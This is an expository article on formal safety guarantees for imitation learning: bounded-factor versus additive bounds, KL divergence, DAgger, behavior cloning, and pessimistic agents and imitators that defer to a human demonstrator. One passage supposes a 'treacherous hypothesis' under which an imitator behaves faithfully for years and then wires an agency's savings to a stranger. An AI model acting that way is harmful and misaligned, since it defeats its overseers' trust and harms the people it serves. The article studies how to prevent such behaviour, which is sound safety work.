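# Formal guarantees that an imitator rarely does what its demonstrator would not

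## Imitators, demonstrators and the probability of events

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by copying a person or group that already knows how, called the *demonstrator*. The learned policy that later acts in the demonstrator's place is the *imitator*. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability based on what has happened so far. Counting how often an imitator picks the wrong action is a natural way to grade it. For safety, it matters more how likely the imitator is to bring about a disaster that the demonstrator would almost never have brought about.

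*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates the problem with a travel agency that has three very fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee sends her colleagues four yes-or-no answers: whether it should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. She works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind her answers. An imitator that sometimes answered for her would save her time. But clients quit once they see that the recommendations do not follow their tastes. One client always wants a Michelin star, so a single restaurant without one would drive that client away.

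A *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, which here means every request that came in and every answer that went out. An *event* is any set of histories. For example, the event "the star-loving client has quit by step 32,768" is the set of all histories in which the client has quit by that step. D is the probability distribution over histories when the demonstrator acts throughout, M is the distribution when the imitator acts, and B is a bad event. We want to compare M(B) with D(B).

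The error rate per action is a poor substitute for that comparison. The agency simulation runs for 32,768 steps, and the star-loving client asks for a restaurant at about one step in sixteen, or about 2,048 times. If an imitator forgets the star once in 10,000 requests, its chance of losing the client during the run is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁴⁸, close to 19 percent. The demonstrator never forgets, so it has no chance of losing the client this way. An imitator that has lost a client, or crashed a car, also faces situations that the demonstrator seldom got into and so left few examples of. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell in which an error rate of ε per action, measured in the demonstrator's own situations, can grow to T²ε over a task of T steps when the imitator's own actions determine the situations it faces.

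### Additive and bounded-factor guarantees

A theorem can bound the imitator's probability of an event, M(B), by adding to the demonstrator's probability, D(B), or by multiplying it. An *additive guarantee* has the form M(B) ≤ D(B) + ε for every event B. The smallest such ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A *bounded-factor guarantee* has the form M(B) ≤ c·D(B), with the same constant c for every event B. The table shows the highest M(B) that each guarantee allows when ε = 0.01 and c = 100.

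| D(B) | Additive, ε = 0.01 | Bounded factor, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1 (no limit) |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 (no limit) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The additive form is by far the more informative of the two for everyday events, but it is close to useless for a one-in-a-billion event because it lets the probability rise ten-million-fold. It would help only if ε shrank to about 10⁻⁹, and no finite amount of ordinary testing is likely to establish an ε that small.

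The bottom rows deserve attention because, as Cohen and colleagues explain, people tolerate one-in-ten mishaps but arrange the world to keep the probability of devastating events well under 1 percent. A low probability under a careful demonstrator is therefore some evidence that an event would be very harmful. On this view, a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1 percent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 percent, although the additive change is about the same. This is only a rule of thumb, since many rare events are harmless (an odd turn of phrase in an email, say), and some are rare only because the demonstrator lacks the skill to bring them about. A bounded factor limits the probability of those events too, which is why sampling only an imitator's successes weakens the guarantee.

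If M(h) ≤ c·D(h) for each history h, then M(B) ≤ c·D(B) for every event B, by summing over the histories in B. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives this one-line proof when comparing a generative model with a "safe" model that never saw a given copyrighted work. The converse is immediate when histories are countable, since a single history is itself an event. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the general version, in which the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over outcomes, apart from outcomes of probability zero.

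For an imitator, the ratio M(h)/D(h) is the product, over all steps, of the imitator's probability for the action taken divided by the demonstrator's. The environment's probabilities cancel because it supplies observations by the same rule whoever acts, so the imitator does not need to model the clients. But small differences compound, so an imitator that never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for any action by more than a factor of 1.001 can still reach a ratio of 1.001³²⁷⁶⁸, more than 10¹⁴, over the agency's run.

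A cap on the ratio is also useful only if the distribution on the right-hand side makes the event unlikely. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that already contains the protected text and an instruction to print it. The safe model is very likely to print it, so D(B) is near one and the bound holds without restraining anything. They think this is the right result, because the copying does not come from training. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet their definition and still enable verbatim copying. The inequality still holds in that case, but a bounded ratio does not guarantee that no copying will happen.

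### KL divergence and what it implies for one event

A common way to keep one policy near another is to limit an average, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*:

KL(M‖D) = Σ M(h) ln( M(h) / D(h) ), summed over all histories h.

KL(M‖D) is the expected log ratio of the imitator M's probability for a history to the demonstrator D's, with the expectation taken over histories that M produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. By convention the value is infinite if M gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under D. So if KL(M‖D) is finite, any event that is impossible under D is also impossible under M, which no additive guarantee with ε above zero can ensure.

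KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the demonstrator never sends a client's passport number to a stranger, and the imitator does so with probability 1 percent but otherwise matches the demonstrator. KL(D‖M), which averages over the demonstrator's behavior, is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. KL(M‖D), which averages over the imitator's, is infinite. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a similar pair to show that a new policy and the demonstrator can each have the same tiny KL from an imitator, while the new policy's KL from the demonstrator is infinite.

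For events that are rare but possible, KL in the right direction gives a bound, though a weak one. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, set out the short derivation. Let K = KL(M‖D), p = M(B) and q = D(B). Sort all histories into two bins, those in B and those outside it. Throwing away detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart (the data-processing inequality), so the divergence between the binned versions is at most K:

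p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

Now split the logarithms. The part p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) never falls below −ln 2, and the part (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) is never negative. What remains is p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

If K = 10 nats and q = 10⁻⁹, the numerator is 10.69 and the denominator is 20.72, so the bound is 0.52. An example shows that this bound is nearly tight. Suppose B depends on one action, which the demonstrator takes one time in a billion and the imitator takes half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. Half of the imitator's histories then have a ratio of 5 × 10⁸, whose logarithm is 20.03, and the other half have a ratio of about one half, whose logarithm is −0.69. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, 9.67 nats, which is below K despite the enormous ratio.

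Capping the ratio M(h)/D(h) limits M(B) far more tightly than capping the KL divergence. If M(h) ≤ e¹⁰·D(h) for every history h, a factor of about 22,000, then an event B with D(B) = 10⁻⁹ has M(B) of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. A cap of 10 nats on KL(M‖D) allows M(B) to be more than 20,000 times larger. The ratio cap implies the KL cap, because KL is an average of the log ratio and an average cannot exceed its largest term, but a KL of 10 nats does not imply any cap on the ratio.

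Making the event rarer under the demonstrator lowers the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of D(B). With a divergence of 10 nats, the simple inequality guarantees that M(B) is below 1 percent only if D(B) is under about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴. Reducing the divergence works better, but even 0.01 nats over a whole run is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 8 in 10,000. The divergence over a run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so 0.001 nats per step comes to 33 nats over the agency's 32,768 steps, more than the 20.7 nats needed to make a one-in-a-billion event certain.

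Vyas and colleagues identify a condition under which a bound on KL gives a stronger guarantee. If the log ratio stays within a fraction η of its average K except with probability δ, then M(B) ≤ e^((1+η)K)·D(B) + δ. The average then behaves like a cap on the log ratio, apart from the added δ, which dominates the bound for a one-in-a-billion event unless it is tiny too. The imitator in the half-the-time example is far from meeting the condition, because its log ratios are 20 and −0.7, neither of them near the mean.

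### Hypotheses, priors and the Bayesian imitator

An imitator does not know D, but it has a record of what the demonstrator did and a set of guesses about her policy. Each guess is a *hypothesis*, and the whole set is the *model class*. Each hypothesis starts with a *prior* weight, and these weights sum to one. After the imitator sees data, a hypothesis's *posterior* weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability, under that hypothesis, of what the demonstrator did.

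In the travel agency, each hypothesis assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to the employee saying yes to a given question for a given client. For one such question, the three possibilities start with equal prior weight, and she answers yes, yes, no. This sequence has probability 2/27, 4/27 and 0 under the three hypotheses, so their posterior weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The third hypothesis had 64 percent of the weight after the two yeses, and the no reduced it to 0. A *Bayesian imitator* uses the Bayesian mixture, which is the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior weights. It says yes next time with probability 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9.

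Suppose the demonstrator has said yes all ten times to the client who always wants a star. The hypothesis "2/3" still has 1.7 percent of the posterior, so the imitator omits the star at the next request with probability 0.57 percent. The demonstrator's probability of omitting it is zero, so KL(M‖D) is infinite, while KL(D‖M) for that step is under 0.006 nats. If the imitator keeps updating on its own answers as though the demonstrator had given them, its chance of ever omitting the star levels off at 1.7 percent. If it stops learning, the 0.57 percent chance recurs at each request, so it almost surely omits the star eventually and the client leaves.

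This holds in general. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Sampling from the mixture, with updates on everything that happens, is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis at random from the prior and acting on it for the whole run. The imitator's probability M(h) of any history h is therefore at least w·D(h), where D(h) is the demonstrator's. So D(B) ≤ M(B)/w for every event B, and KL(D‖M) ≤ ln(1/w), however long the run. With twelve such questions, the agency's model class has 3¹² = 531,441 members, and a uniform prior limits the divergence to 13.2 nats. This bounded-factor guarantee ensures that the imitator does not miss what the demonstrator does, but it does not limit what the imitator adds. Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the same point about Bayesian imitators: only the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is reliably small. Limiting what the imitator adds requires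 a further device, such as letting the imitator hand the choice back to the demonstrator when its hypotheses disagree.

All of this assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true demonstrator is in the model class and so w is above zero. If the employee actually says yes half the time, no hypothesis in the class is correct, and the odds of "2/3" over "1/3" double with each yes and halve with each no. After 55 yeses and 45 noes, the imitator assigns "2/3" 1,024 times the probability of "1/3", although both are wrong.

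One remedy is a wider class. Cohen and colleagues (2022) give the example of every program that computes a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. Few demonstrators would fall outside this class, but one whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long gets a weight on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which raises the limit of ln(1/w) to nearly 700 nats. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability will fail in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think an imitator would plausibly still avoid a bad event if the closest hypothesis in its class makes that event unlikely, but they do not prove it.

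## Guarantees for tasks that can start over, 2010 to 2020, and their later refinement

Most formal work on imitation concerns tasks that start over, such as laps of a race track or levels of a video game. These settings are more forgiving than the travel agency, where a client who has quit does not come back. Each run, or *episode*, lasts T steps, and nothing that happens in one episode affects the next, so a learner that crashes can try again.

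### Why small errors compound

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation and that each step costs between 0 and 1. An imitator trains on recordings of her episodes. In the situations she reaches, it picks a different action with average probability ε per step. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what she would have done, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most its error rate at that step, ε_t. After the mistake, it may be in a situation that she never showed it. In the worst case every remaining step then costs 1, so the mistake adds at most T to the total. Summing over all steps gives the T²ε bound of Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The extra cost of using the imitator is at most

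T·(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T·Tε = T²ε.

Here Tε limits the chance that the imitator ever leaves the demonstrator's path, and the remaining T is the price of leaving it.

The growth with the square of T is real, not just the result of a loose proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The program is given the correct previous item in training but its own previous output in use. With an error rate of 0.1 percent in training and a sequence of 100 items, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not make later ones more likely.

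The same thing happened when Ross and colleagues trained programs to play games. They had a human steer a kart around a track that floats in space. A program that learned only from those laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because the human's laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator (a planning program) always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against one, because no demonstration had shown how to get free.

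### Labels for the imitator's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The demonstrator acts first, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded situations and actions. That policy then acts, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner adds these labeled situations to all the earlier data, fits a new policy, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

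Let ε now be the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations that the imitator reaches. Suppose the imitator acts for the first k steps of an episode and the demonstrator acts for the rest. Let u be the most that one wrong action can increase the expected loss if the demonstrator takes over right after it. Raising k by one changes who acts at only one step, so it adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step. Over all T steps, the imitator's expected loss therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε.

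If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is close to T and the bound is T²ε again.

DAgger makes ε small only if the policy class contains a single policy that does well across the situations that come up in training. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained policies has a loss within order 1/T of a benchmark, measured on the situations that policy itself leads to. The benchmark is the loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the training situations. The proof assumes a bounded, strongly convex loss and unlimited episodes per round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, their bound on the number of rounds rises to the order of T².

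After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the DAgger policy never fell off the floating track. But half-trained policies drove the kart during training, and the game put it back in the middle of the track whenever it fell.

### Fewer labels, same assumptions

Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, studied imitation by training a classifier on the demonstrator's actions. If the classifier has error rate ε, the imitator's expected reward is within order √ε of the demonstrator's, and within order ε if the demonstrator is nearly optimal. According to Cohen and colleagues, the result assumes that a deterministic policy can come arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's value and that the learner has repeated access to identical copies of the environment. They report that the method needs on the order of T³/ε labels.

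Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, cut this number by letting the learner choose when to query the demonstrator instead of watching whole episodes. Cohen and colleagues give the new count as order T log(T³/ε) labels before the learner can act alone for an episode of T steps with an error rate below ε. Ignoring constants, 100 steps and a target of 1 percent would take about 1,800 labels by this count, compared with 100 million by the T³/ε count. The result also requires realizability and a class of finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way.

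All these results assume repeated episodes and a bounded loss. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that every earlier formal result on imitation learning needed an environment that restarts. They note that a good simulator could supply the restarts, but doubt that anyone could simulate the clients of a software salesperson who works by email. With a loss of at most 1 per step, a catastrophe counts for no more than T ordinary mistakes, so a guarantee on the expected total loss can hold despite a small chance of catastrophe.

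### Whether interaction beats copying

For over a decade, theorists took the T² growth as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the question. *Behavior cloning* means fitting a policy to recorded episodes with no further access to the demonstrator. Their version picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Let the class be a finite set Π that contains the demonstrator, let her be deterministic, and let R be the most reward that an episode can yield. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of hers by at most

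8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound on the shortfall does not depend explicitly on the episode length T. If every step can earn up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The improvement comes from counting whole episodes instead of steps. The derivation of T²ε summed errors over steps, which made the chance of ever leaving the demonstrator's path Tε. A deterministic hypothesis that departs from her somewhere in a fraction p of her episodes matches all n recorded episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, however long they are, so the hypotheses that match all n probably have p no larger than about ln|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues add that the chance of departing at some point is the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator is acting, since the two episodes coincide until the first disagreement. The bound on p therefore also holds for the imitator's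 own episodes, without any extra factor.

They also prove that interaction cannot improve on this in general. For any n and T, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm, interactive or not, falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times T/n. This holds even though the demonstrator can recover from any mistake in that problem by losing 1 unit of reward.

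There are exceptions. If the class has a separate policy for every step, ln|Π| grows with T and cloning's shortfall again grows as T², while DAgger still does better when recovering from a mistake loses little reward. Foster and colleagues also construct problems in which an interactive learner does better because it can skip a complicated first move and learn to repair the consequences, or can visit a revealing state that the demonstrator never enters. With a randomizing demonstrator, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n in general. The guarantees also depend on realizability. If the best available policy still errs at a rate ε per step, the bound for ordinary cloning contains a term of order RTε, and Foster and colleagues show that this is tight.

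In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a simulated walker did no worse relative to its demonstrator as the episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. Small language models that had to close sequences of brackets did worse as the sequences grew longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer sequences need a more complex policy and so a larger policy class.

### Noisy answers and a limited number of queries

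DAgger has the demonstrator label every situation the imitator visits, which takes a lot of her time if she is a person. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) bounds both the imitator's errors and its number of queries, even when her answers are noisy. Each answer is a random draw from probabilities that depend on an unknown function in a known class F. The imitator tries to match the action she is most likely to choose. The *margin* in a situation is the gap between the probabilities of her most likely and second most likely actions. The imitator queries when its estimate of the margin is small compared with its uncertainty, which it measures by how far the functions that fit her earlier answers can differ from its current estimate of the unknown function in that situation.

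The basic theorem covers a sequence of separate decisions, even if an adversary chooses the situations. If the class is finite and the margin never falls below m, the imitator's extra errors are at most of order ln|F|/m, and its queries at most of order E·ln|F|/m², up to logarithmic factors. E is the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which a wrong hypothesis can fit all the earlier ones and still miss the next. For a finite class it can be as large as |F| − 1. With 1,000 hypotheses and a margin of 0.2, the expressions give about 35 extra errors and, at the largest possible E, about 170,000 queries. Apart from logarithmic factors, neither number grows with the number of decisions. Sekhari and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind on the class is unavoidable in the worst case.

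Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to episodes of many steps. There, the terms for low margins count only steps on the path that a noise-free demonstrator would take, even if the imitator leaves that path. They also show that learning from recordings of a noisy demonstrator can require a number of samples exponential in T. This is compatible with the finding of Foster and colleagues that interaction has no general advantage even when the demonstrator randomizes, because the two results use different targets. Foster and colleagues compare the imitator with the demonstrator as she actually behaves, randomness included, while Sekhari and colleagues aim to learn the policy she would follow without the noise.

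The second target, the noise-free policy, is wrong for the travel agency, because randomness that looks like noise can be part of what the imitator has to copy. If a client wants vegetarian restaurants two times in three, the noise-free policy recommends them every time. In Cohen and colleagues' simulation, a client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other taste as under the client's own. Always recommending vegetarian restaurants multiplies that ratio by 1.5 at each request, so the client quits by the twelfth.

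### What remains for very rare events

Guarantees of this kind are additive, which makes them weak for very rare events. The analysis by Foster and colleagues makes the size of the added error easy to work out. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between M and D, Σ(√M(h) − √D(h))² summed over all histories h, is at most 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n. By the data-processing inequality, which holds here as it does for KL divergence, √M(B) exceeds √D(B) by at most the square root of this distance. Squaring gives

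M(B) ≤ 2·D(B) + 4·ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

If the agency could start over, with its class of 531,441 hypotheses and 1,000 recorded episodes, the added term at δ = 0.01 would be about 7 percent, whatever the value of D(B). Reducing that term to one in a billion would take about 70 billion episodes.

A sharper analysis would not remove the problem. Suppose a situation comes up in one episode out of n, and one possible demonstrator always turns left there while another always turns right. The chance that n recordings never include the situation is about 37 percent. In that case, an imitator that must act by itself still has to turn one way or the other. One of the two demonstrators never turns the way the imitator favors, so for that demonstrator there is an event B with D(B) = 0 and M(B) at least 1/(2n). This rules out any bounded-factor guarantee.

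Asking the demonstrator can prevent a mistake only if the answer arrives before the imitator acts. In the procedure of Sekhari and colleagues, the imitator plays its own prediction and then decides whether to query, so the answer improves only its later choices.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for an environment that never restarts. The agent seeks reward, a number between 0 and 1 at each step, instead of imitating a demonstrator. But it can let a demonstrator, whom they call the *mentor*, choose its action.

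The agent considers a countable set of *world-models*, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the action. It weights them by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects world-models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, say 95 percent. It scores each plan by its expected discounted reward in the selected world-model where that reward is lowest, and prefers the plan with the highest score.

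To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random from its posterior, then computes how well a mentor who fits that hypothesis would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

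Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the query probability goes to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, and neither gives a convergence rate. Cohen and Hutter point out that bounds on total lost reward are impossible in general environments because of traps, meaning irreversible mistakes.

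Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Let μ be the true environment and μ_E a copy of it in which the reward is zero forever after E happens. Until E happens, they make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E. If μ_E is among the environments the agent includes in its worst-case calculation, any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose another action, or defer if no other action is better.

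What remains is to show that μ_E stays in the set. The weight of the true environment goes up and down with the data, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value w(μ) is at most 1/k. It follows that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice, over its whole lifetime. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognize it when it happens. It is enough that the class includes μ_E, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by admitting every world-model within certain limits of computing time and memory, and by restricting E to events that a program can check within similar limits.

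This can require extreme pessimism. If the true environment starts with weight 0.001 and μ_E has a millionth of that, a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over. They offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

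As a corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would take with probability zero. This guarantee does not extend to actions that she would take only rarely. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2. However close β is to 1, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. If an observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and a slightly biased one, the agent's choices will, with probability 1, make the observer 99 percent sure of the bias. The mentor's choices would do so with probability at most about 1 percent. If the observer required much greater certainty, the agent's choices would still provide it with probability 1, but the mentor's would do so far more rarely, so no constant c gives M(B) ≤ c·D(B) for every event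 B.

The safety theorem permits this because it exempts steps that the mentor takes. If the observer's test is simple enough for the theorem to cover, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not choose the toss that decides the test. But it can still choose heads often enough beforehand that one ordinary flip by the mentor decides it.

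## An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree, 2021–2022

Cohen and Hutter's reward-seeking agent judges each plan by the worst world-model that is still plausible. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) applied the same kind of pessimism to imitation. Their *pessimistic imitator* gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities often add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator makes a *query*, meaning that the demonstrator chooses the action at that step.

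A Bayesian imitator reliably does what the demonstrator does, but it may also do things she would never do. The pessimistic imitator avoids this weakness by taking each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, that probability cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. A *treacherous hypothesis* is one that predicts her perfectly for years and then wrongly predicts, for example, that she will wire the agency's savings to a stranger. If this hypothesis has 99 percent of the posterior weight and the truth has 1 percent, a Bayesian imitator would wire the money with probability 99 percent. The pessimistic imitator would never wire it on its own and would query her instead, provided that 1 percent is enough to count as plausible.

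According to Cohen and colleagues, experimenters had already built imitators that ask for help. Zhang and Cho (2017) predicted the imitator's error and handed control to the demonstrator when the prediction crossed a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) handed over control when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough. Hoque and colleagues (2021) kept the demonstrator in control until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold, because people often find consecutive queries more convenient than scattered ones. Their method made more queries but interrupted the demonstrator less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart.

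### A single run

Cohen and colleagues consider a single run with no resets, even for training. At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation. The imitator does not need to model the environment, which can be random and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

A general demonstrator is harder to handle. She can also act at random, with probabilities that depend on the whole history. No history occurs twice, so the imitator cannot count how often she did something in exactly the same situation. It also cannot learn simply by discarding hypotheses that predict wrongly, since a surprising answer rarely refutes a hypothesis about someone who acts at random.

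The only restriction on the demonstrator is realizability, meaning that her policy must be in the imitator's model class. That class can be finite or countably infinite, so it can include all programs. If it contains only programs that run in linear time, the imitator becomes computable but is still far from practical. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues still described it as intractable.

Training never ends, but it becomes less frequent. The imitator queries the demonstrator often at first, then gradually acts by itself more as the hypotheses that remain plausible come to agree.

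### What the imitator computes at each step

The imitator makes four calculations before each action.

1. It updates the posterior, counting only the steps at which the demonstrator chose, since the imitator's own actions are not evidence about her.
2. It finds the *top set*. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of those ranked at or above it. The threshold α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks in advance.
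3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives, and it chooses the action itself with that probability.
4. It adds up these minima. The shortfall from one is the *query probability*, θ.

The earlier yes-or-no question, with the hypotheses "1/3", "2/3" and "1" equally likely at the start, illustrates all four. After the demonstrator has said yes twice, the posterior weights are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, or about 7, 29 and 64 percent.

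Let α be 0.1. The hypothesis "1" is included because it ranks first. The next, "2/3", has 29 percent of the weight, and the running total is 93 percent. The ratio is 0.31, which is above α, so "2/3" is included too. The last hypothesis has a ratio of 0.07 and is excluded. Between the two included hypotheses, the lower probability is 2/3 for yes and 0 for no. The imitator therefore says yes with probability 2/3, never says no without querying, and queries with probability 1/3.

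The table shows how the same step changes with α.

| α | Top set | Says yes itself | Says no itself | Queries (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "1" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | "1", "2/3" | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | "1", "2/3", "1/3" | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

If the imitator answers by itself, the weights don't change. If it queries and she says no, the weight of "1" drops to zero and the other two hypotheses have weights of 1/3 and 2/3. With α still at 0.1, both are in the top set. The lowest probability they give is 1/3 for yes and 1/3 for no, so the query probability is again 1/3.

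In the first row of the table, where α = 0.5, the imitator says yes every time and never queries, so its weights never change. If the demonstrator says yes only two times in three, the imitator will never correct its error.

In the second row, the imitator can still differ from the demonstrator when the truth is in the top set. If "2/3" is correct, yes comes up with probability 2/3 from the imitator and 1/3 × 2/3 from queries, or 8/9 in total. This is 4/3 times the demonstrator's own probability of 2/3, and 4/3 equals 1 + θ. No action can exceed this factor while the truth is in the top set, because the imitator's own share is at most the demonstrator's probability and queries add θ times that probability.

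### Two theorems that need each other

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| the number of available actions. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits the query probabilities θₜ over an endless run:

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The sum covers every step, and the expectation is over histories in which the imitator acts. Since the right-hand side is finite, the query probability must shrink toward zero. For example, the expected number of steps with a query probability of 10 percent or more is at most 1,000 times the right-hand side.

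An imitator can satisfy the theorem and still never stop querying. For example, one that queried with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy it easily, because the cubes of these probabilities sum to about 2.6. It would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million. In general, the expected number of queries in t steps is at most t^(2/3)·s^(1/3), where s is the right-hand side of the theorem's bound, so the fraction of steps with queries goes to zero.

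Theorem 2 says that the true hypothesis is in the top set at every step, forever, with probability at least

1 − α/w.

In the small case w is 1/3, so α = 0.1 gives a guarantee of 70 percent and α = 0.01 gives 97 percent. With α = 0.5 the expression is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This is appropriate, because an imitator with that α can lock itself into a wrong answer.

Either theorem would be easy to satisfy alone. An imitator that never queries meets Theorem 1 with a sum of zero, however badly it behaves, and one that always queries matches the demonstrator perfectly because she chooses every action. Together the theorems show that the imitator queries her less and less and that, with high probability, it never discards the true hypothesis. The paper's three remaining theorems build on these two. They show that the imitator's own choices converge to hers, and they bound its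 KL divergence from her and the probability of events that she makes unlikely.

Lowering the threshold α strengthens Theorem 2 but weakens Theorem 1. A smaller α admits more hypotheses to the top set, which lowers the minima and raises the query probability. Dividing α by ten divides the failure probability in Theorem 2 by ten, but it multiplies the bound in Theorem 1 by a thousand. Theorem 2 gives a useful guarantee only if α is below w. If α shrinks in proportion to w, the query bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so making the prior weight ten times smaller makes the bound about ten thousand times larger.

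Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. The designers would have to estimate w, since they presumably do not know the true policy. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance for doing so, because everything depends on the prior.

### Where the bounds come from

The proof of Theorem 2 tracks the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight. In the small case, where "2/3" is the true hypothesis, its weight after two yeses is 2/7, so the reciprocal is 3.5. If the imitator queries and the demonstrator says yes, the weight falls to 2/9 and the reciprocal rises to 4.5. If she says no, the weight rises to 2/3 and the reciprocal falls to 1.5. She says yes two times in three, so the expected reciprocal after her answer is 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 3.5, the same as before.

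This is a general fact about Bayes' rule. Each answer multiplies the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight by the mixture's probability of that answer divided by the true probability. Averaging over the demonstrator's answers cancels the true probabilities and leaves a sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is at most one, so the expected reciprocal never rises. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation has a chance of at most α/w of ever reaching 1/α. While the weight stays above α, the truth is in the top set, because its weight only has to reach α times a running total that is at most one. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relied on the same fact about the weight of the true environment.

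Theorem 1 is harder to prove. Cohen and colleagues first consider a learner that sees all of the demonstrator's actions. It averages the predictions of the n hypotheses with the most posterior weight, in proportion to those weights. They prove that the expected squared error of this average, summed over all actions and steps, is at most 6/w + 3 for any n.

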